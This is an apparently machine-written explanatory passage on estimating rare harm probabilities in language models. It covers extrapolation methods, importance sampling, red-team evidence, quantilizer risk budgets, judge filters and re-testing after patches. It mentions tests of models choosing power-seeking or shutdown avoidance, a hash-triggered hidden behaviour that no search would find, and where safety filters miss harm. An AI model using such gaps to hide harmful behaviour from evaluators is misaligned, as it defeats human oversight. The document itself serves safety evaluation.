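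In one experiment closer to ordinary use, they wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of how many prompts would lead to the misaligned choice were off by an average factor of 11, compared with more than 10,000 for forecasts using the bell curve.

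A line can't predict a failure with a separate cause. In the earlier example, one input in a million led to harm one time in a hundred, and the rest were safe. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 0.1% chance of including one of the bad ones. If it includes none, the ten highest scores all come from safe inputs.

### Extending a line from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of the reference policy, such as the model before safety training. Logit-path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, blends the two models' token probabilities and measures the harm rate at several blends where harm is common. It then fits a line to the logarithm of the rate and extends that line to estimate the reference policy's harm rate.

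Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a version of this. They trained the model Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords in a way that doesn't leak information through timing, and counted a failure whenever it wrote an ordinary comparison. For each token, the blended model has

ln p_α = ln p_original + α · (ln p_original − ln p_trained) − a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

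Setting α = −1 gives the trained model, and α = 0 gives the original. Values above zero go past the original in the unsafe direction. A line fitted to 4,096 outputs from four blends, with α between 3 and 4.5, came within a factor of about 2.5 of the true rates for both models. Reichherzer and colleagues admit that this accuracy was partly luck. Direct counting took about 87 times as many outputs.

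Their own method, ALE, needs only one blend. The harm rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful outputs, so its logarithm changes at the average rate at which the logarithms of those probabilities change, with each output counted by its share of the harm. Sampling from the blend and keeping only the failures gives outputs in exactly these shares. Therefore

slope of ln P(α) = the average, over sampled failures y, of the slope of ln p_α(y).

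The two models' token probabilities give each failure's slope without any further sampling.

In the password example, 1,024 outputs at α = 4.5 contained 124 failures, a rate of 12%. If the slope were 1.6, the estimate for the trained model, 5.5 units away, would be 0.12 × e^−8.8, or about 1.8 × 10^−5. If the true slope were 10% steeper over that whole distance, the true rate would be 2.4 times lower, and the same error in slope would have a larger effect over a longer distance.

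ALE came within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 rates, the lowest of which were a few in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same outputs by importance sampling. The comparison is most useful for longer programs, which can fail in several ways. Below, coverage is the share of the target model's known failures whose exact program also appeared among the blend's failures. A ratio of 1 is a perfect estimate.

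| Direct count | Coverage | ALE, ratio to direct count | Importance sampling, ratio to direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^−4 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1.0 × 10^−4 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 8.0 × 10^−5 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 3.9 × 10^−3 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 9.0 × 10^−5 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 1.9 × 10^−4 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

When coverage was poor, importance sampling gave estimates up to 77 times too low, and in one case a single lucky failure made the estimate 11 times too high. The line was more accurate for these programs, though its estimate for the rarest one was still eight times too low. Importance sampling was more accurate than the line when coverage was good. An evaluator can't use coverage to choose between the two methods, because measuring it requires a collection of the target model's own failures.

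The line also gives a wrong estimate when the less safe model misbehaves in a different way from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives dangerous answers with probability 10^−6 and writes destructive code with probability 10^−5. Blending raises the first to 10% and leaves the second unchanged. Nearly all the failures in the blend are then dangerous answers, so a line through the blends' failure rates extrapolates to about 10^−6, while the true p is 11 times as high. More samples from the same blends would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

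Reichherzer and colleagues tested one model on fixed prompts and short pieces of code, where a program could recognise every failure. No one has shown that the line stays straight down to the 10^−8 in the quantilizer example. The method also requires the full token probabilities of both models, which usually only the developer has.

### Estimating without a harmful example

Activation extrapolation doesn't require any failures, even in a related model. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimates how often a chosen token ranks first across ordinary inputs. Just before a model ranks the possible next tokens, its state is a list of numbers (512 in the models Wu and Hilton tested).

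1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the state for each.
2. Find the smallest shift from the average state that would put the target token first, measured in units that account for how much the states normally vary.
3. Split every recorded state into a part *a* along the direction of that shift and a remainder *b*, so that the two are uncorrelated.
4. Combine every *a* with every *b*, and count the share of combinations that would put the target first.

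This makes n² artificial states from n real ones. Suppose the target requires both an unusual *a* and an unusual *b*, which occur independently, each in one of every 10,000 inputs. The true probability is 10^−8, so the chance that any of 65,536 inputs has both is only 0.07%. But about 6.6 of those inputs have the unusual *a* and about 6.6 have the unusual *b*. Pairing them gives about 43 successful combinations out of 4.3 billion, which is an estimate of about 10^−8.

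The estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the unusual *a* and *b* occur independently. If they always occur on the same inputs, the true probability is 10^−4, which is 10,000 times the estimate, and if they never occur together, it is zero. Step 3 removes only correlation, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD mostly overestimates rare events, which they attribute to extreme values in the network's activity that remain after the rescaling. Importance sampling beat QLD in Wu and Hilton's experiment, though QLD did better on some inputs in the later tests described above.

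Parulekar and Liu's alternative (July 2026) applies staged sampling to the internal states. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the recorded states, then moves through it in stages toward states where the target token ranks first. The score can rise smoothly because states, unlike text, can change by tiny amounts. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method's weak point is the fitted distribution. If it is wrong in the tails, the estimate is wrong too, and some of the states the method reaches may be ones that no input can produce.

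### When searching is hopeless but estimating is easy

Wu and Hilton use a hash function to argue for methods that don't search. SHA-256 turns any text into 256 bits that look random. No computer can feasibly find a text that produces a particular result, and gradient-guided attacks don't help. But the probability of that result is easy to estimate by treating the bits as fair coin tosses, which gives 2^−256, or about 10^−77. If a network computed something similar and caused harm on one result, a red team would never find the harmful input, and importance sampling would return zero. An evaluator who understood the mechanism could still estimate p.

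The argument proves that estimating the probability of harm can be easier than finding an input that causes it, but it doesn't make the coin-toss assumption safe. If someone built the harmful result into the network by hashing a phrase that one user in a million types, p would be 10^−6, but the estimate would still be 10^−77, and nothing in the network's calculations would reveal the phrase. Whether the mechanism is dangerous therefore depends on where the stored result came from.

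The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, hopes to replace search with estimates deduced from a network's internal structure, assuming that its parts are independent unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. Part of the appeal is that training to lower an estimate like QLD's could reduce harms that no search has found, whereas lowering an importance sampling estimate amounts to finding harmful inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Wu and Hilton call QLD an early proof of concept, and Parulekar and Liu's work in July 2026 was still at that stage, with the same small models and single-token events. Neither paper has a method for estimating the probability of a harmful answer of several hundred tokens, where the model has a new internal state at each token.

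## Deciding whether the reference policy passes

Suppose a company wants a quantilizer with q = 0.05 to carry out 10,000 separate office tasks, with one action per task. The company will accept at most a 1% chance that any of these actions is harmful. Each action is harmful with probability at most p/q, and the chance of at least one harmful action can't exceed the sum over all of them, so

chance of harm in the run ≤ 10,000 × p/0.05 = 200,000 × p.

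To keep this at or below 1%, p must be at most 5 × 10^−8, or one harmful output in 20 million. The sum is valid even if the actions aren't independent, but every task has to come from D, regardless of what the quantilizer did on earlier tasks.

The designer has three results for the reference policy. A red team's attacks succeeded 30% of the time, 100,000 plain samples contained no harm, and importance sampling gives an estimate of 10^−8 for p.

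### What each result implies

The formula doesn't include the attacks' 30% success rate, so the limit on harm would be the same if they had succeeded 3% or 90% of the time. The success rate could count against the policy only if the designer also knew how many ordinary inputs resemble the attacks. If more than 1 in 6 million did, they alone would push p above 5 × 10^−8. Kaur compared two well-known sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the attack prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This confirms that attacks differ from ordinary use, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users send something like them.

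The plain samples limit p to 3 × 10^−5. Multiplying that by 200,000 gives 6, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Even if the actions were independent, the chance of harm could be as high as 99.8%. The clean result is also weak evidence that the policy meets the requirement, because a policy with ten times the permitted p would still produce 100,000 clean samples 95% of the time.

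The importance sampling estimate implies a chance of harm of at most 200,000 × 10^−8, or 0.2%. If the estimate is right, the policy passes by a factor of five. Sampling noise probably wouldn't use up that margin, because with a standard error of 30%, a value two standard errors above the estimate still gives only 0.32%. But a kind of harm that the proposal missed easily could. If it occurred in 1 ordinary case in 25 million, it would add 4 × 10^−8 to p and use up the whole margin, and the 100,000 plain samples had only a 0.4% chance of containing an example. Whether the policy passes therefore depends on the proposal's coverage, which can't be confirmed from the estimate.

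### How sure the designer has to be

Let c be the probability that the estimate misses an important kind of harm. The plain samples leave room for almost certain harm in that case, so a cautious designer should treat it as certain:

chance of harm ≤ (1 − c) × 0.2% + c.

This stays within 1% only if c is at most 0.8%, so the designer has to be at least 99.2% sure of the coverage. If the designer has good reason to think that missed harm would add no more than 10^−6 to p, the chance of harm in the bad case is at most about 20%, and c can be as high as 4%.

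A designer who initially thinks a missed harm is as likely as not needs evidence that lowers the odds by a factor of 124. A clean result from the most effective search in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues would multiply the odds by 0.42 at best. Six clean searches would be enough if their misses were independent and the missed harm were as easy to find as the failures planted in those tests. Neither condition is likely to hold here, so the policy doesn't pass on the present evidence.

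### Ways to meet the requirement

The company can collect more evidence or change the plan so that it needs less. The table shows how many plain samples each plan would need, if all of them were harmless, to give a low enough 95% upper limit. These figures don't depend on a proposal's coverage.

| Plan | Largest acceptable p | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan (q = 0.05, 10,000 actions) | 5 × 10^−8 | 60 million |
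| q = 0.5 | 5 × 10^−7 | 6 million |
| 1,000 actions | 5 × 10^−7 | 6 million |
| q = 0.5 and 1,000 actions | 5 × 10^−6 | 600,000 |
| Reference policy alone (q = 1) | 10^−6 | 3 million |
| Original plan, with a filter that misses 1 harmful output in 16 | 8 × 10^−7 | 3.75 million |

Sixty million samples would be enough to decide whether the policy passes if the judge is reliable, but a good policy could easily fail. If p is 10^−8, the run has a 45% chance of containing at least one harmful output, which would fail the policy. Planning in advance to draw 95 million samples and allow one harmful output would give the same upper limit, and this policy would pass 75% of the time. If the judge wrongly flags one output in 10,000, people would also have to reread about 6,000 false alarms from the 60-million-sample run.

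A 95% upper limit of 1% on p doesn't mean that the chance of harm is 1%, because p could still be above the limit. Littlewood and Wright (1997) make this point about nuclear reactor shutdown software in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. Being 99% confident that the software's failure rate is below one in a thousand leaves a 1% chance that the rate is higher, possibly so high that the software fails every time. They prefer to state the requirement as the probability that the software handles a given number of future demands without a failure.

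That calculation needs a prior, a judgement of how likely each value of p was before testing. If every value was equally likely, the average value of p after n clean samples is about 1/n. The chance of harm in the run is then at most 200,000/n, which falls to 1% after 20 million clean samples and 0.33% after 60 million. A designer who doubts this prior can look for the worst case instead. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the lowest probability of future failure-free operation across a collection of Bayesian inference problems.

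Raising q to 0.5 cuts the required sample tenfold but gives up much of the benefit of using a quantilizer. On average, its choices would rank above 75% of the reference policy's actions by proxy score, compared with 97.5% at q = 0.05. Even with no selection, the existing 100,000 samples wouldn't be enough, because they show only that the reference policy's chance of causing harm over 10,000 actions is at most 30%.

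Taking fewer actions doesn't lower the quality of each choice. The existing samples support 16 actions at q = 0.05, or 166 at q = 0.5. A company could start with a short run while it collects more samples, but it has to count every action against the same 1%.

### Removing outputs that the judge flags

The company could also run a judge on every candidate output and discard whatever it flags before the quantilizer ranks the rest. If the judge misses a share m of the harmful outputs, p falls to about m × p. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on the same 1,040 responses to attacks, 48 of which a human annotator had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the 48 (m = 6%), and OpenAI Moderation missed 35 (m = 73%).

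The existing 100,000 samples would be enough only if a filter missed no more than 1 in 600 harmful outputs. To show that with 95% confidence, the filter would have to catch every one of about 1,800 harmful outputs, in the same mix as the policy's own failures. This brings back the coverage problem, because nobody can test the filter on a kind of harm that nobody has found. Misses also cluster by subject. For example, 23 of OpenAI Moderation's 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation, which it has no category for.

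The samples need to be labelled by a different and more reliable judge than the one used as the filter. If the same judge both labels and filters, and it finds no harm in the 100,000 samples, the filter would have let all of them through. The harm that remains after filtering is the harm this judge misses, and neither the clean samples nor the estimate measures it.

Filtering removes some useful outputs. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 2% of the responses that the annotator considered harmless, but those were responses to attacks. The relevant figure is the share of ordinary outputs that the filter removes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a deployed filter's refusal rate on production traffic during the first week, a comparable measure.

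### What happens after a patch

If the developer retrains the policy to stop the red team's attacks from working, the result is a new reference policy with its own p. The clean samples and the estimate of 10^−8 describe the old policy. The evaluator can recompute the importance weights using the new policy's probabilities, but the proposal was designed to reach the old policy's failures and may almost never produce the new policy's failures.

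Adding a filter preserves more of the evidence than retraining, which can make any output more likely. If the filter replaces each blocked output with a harmless refusal, no other output becomes more likely, so p can't rise and any valid upper limit on it still holds.

Software engineers have long treated a repaired program as unproven. Bertolino and Strigini (1996) write in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that testing restarts from scratch after a fix, because nobody can tell whether a particular fix has made the program more reliable. Littlewood and Wright argue that even repeating the original test in full can be too lenient. The reactor software originally had to handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If it failed on demand 1,000, their calculation would require 5,635 failure-free demands after the fix, because an early failure suggests poor quality.

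Repeating one fixed test also lets a bad system pass eventually by luck. A policy with p exactly at the limit of 5 × 10^−8 has a 5% chance of producing 60 million clean samples. If the developer makes ten patches that change nothing and tests after each, the chance of at least one pass is 40%. Littlewood and Wright guard against this with longer tests, but they assume that a fix never makes the system worse. They acknowledge that a bad fix could increase the failure rate without limit.

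A clean result from rerunning the same attacks is weak evidence that p is low, because the developer has trained the policy to resist them. In the earlier example, a search finds harm 90% of the time when p is high and 10% of the time when p is low, so a clean result multiplies the odds that p is high by 1/9. If retraining lowers the 90% to 12% and leaves the 10% unchanged, a clean result multiplies those odds by 0.88/0.90, or about 0.98.

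Tests of software repairs show how often a fix stops only the known attack. In *P2Patch* (2026), 41% of runs produced a patch that blocked the original exploit but later failed against another exploit of the same vulnerability. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) let an AI attacker respond to each repair, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they aren't independent trials.

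A fresh search is more informative. *ARES* (2026) reports that the rate of discovered failures fell from 63.5% to 4.3% in a second round of red-teaming after a repair. The remaining failures were different in kind and often involved complex reasoning or ambiguous requests. The drop is good evidence that the repair worked against that search, but it doesn't measure p.

The judge's accuracy may also differ on the new policy's outputs. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example with a judge that correctly labels 90% of good outputs and 95% of bad ones. If it correctly labels only 87% of the changed system's good outputs, a real improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of 0.25 points.

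### What a report must state

Published reports often leave out what a reader needs to repeat these calculations. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and 18 left the definition to the judge model. Kaur looked at nine documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. A report has to state the following for others to check a verdict like the one above.

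1. The ordinary distribution D, including where the inputs came from, which users or tasks they leave out, and the policy's prompt and sampling settings. A model of ordinary users could supply the inputs, and Angell and colleagues name building one as valuable future work.

2. The definition of harm and the judge's cut-off. When Wan and colleagues applied two cut-offs to the same scores on a five-point scale, the success rate was 4.6% with one and 1.3% with the other.

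3. The judge's error rates on this policy's outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy on responses to attacks often fell close to chance, though the labels covered only responses that another judge had already flagged. If t is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags and u is the share of harmless ones, a relation given by Chouldechova and colleagues can be solved for the true rate:

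   p = (flagged share − u)/(t − u).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to this kind of correction. That doesn't make an estimate near 5 × 10^−8 reliable, because even showing that the false-alarm rate u is below that level would take about 60 million harmless outputs with no false alarms. The report should therefore also include how many flagged outputs people reread and how many they confirmed as harmful.

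4. How the red team generated its attacks, including the attacker model and its settings, any attacks it discarded, the number of tries per attack, and what counts as one independent trial. Kaur also asks for the search's success rate on a model with a known failure and its rate on an acceptable model.

5. The importance weights, with both probabilities behind each one, so that others can recompute the estimate and see how much of it comes from a few samples.

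6. The upper limit on p, next to the estimate, with the number of samples and harmful outputs behind it. In the company's case, the report would give 3 × 10^−5 beside 10^−8.

7. The assumptions that the verdict needs. Here they are that the proposal covers every important kind of harm, that the tasks come from D, and that the tested policy is the one the quantilizer will use. If plain sampling can't reach the required limit at a feasible cost, Kaur recommends saying so and naming the other evidence that the developer relies on.
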